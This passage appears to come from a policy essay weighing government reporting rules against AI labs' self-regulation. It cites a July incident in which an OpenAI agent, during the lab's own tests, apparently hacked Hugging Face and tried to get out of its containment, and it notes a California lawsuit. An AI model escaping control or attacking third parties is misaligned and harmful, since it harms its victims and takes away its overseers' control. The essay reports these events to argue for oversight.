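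Unlike the labs, governments can prosecute, and they can require every company in their territory to report, so that a careless host doesn't undo the work of the others. In June they knew too little, and they chose a rule that Anthropic could apply only by shutting everyone out. An order to close named accounts or report certain incidents would have needed less from Anthropic's systems, but officials would have had to know which accounts and incidents mattered, and the companies held most of that information.

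The July attack is the strongest reason not to rely on the labs alone, because it came from a lab. OpenAI had no hostile customer to ban, and limits on who could buy GPT-5.6 did not apply to OpenAI's own tests. A company in that position has to investigate itself and decide how much to tell the victim. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking, according to a CyberScoop headline. A lawsuit can establish afterwards what a lab knew, but Hugging Face needed to know on 9 July, when the agent first tried to get out. A reporting rule would help only if it covered a lab's own experiments as well as its customers' misuse.
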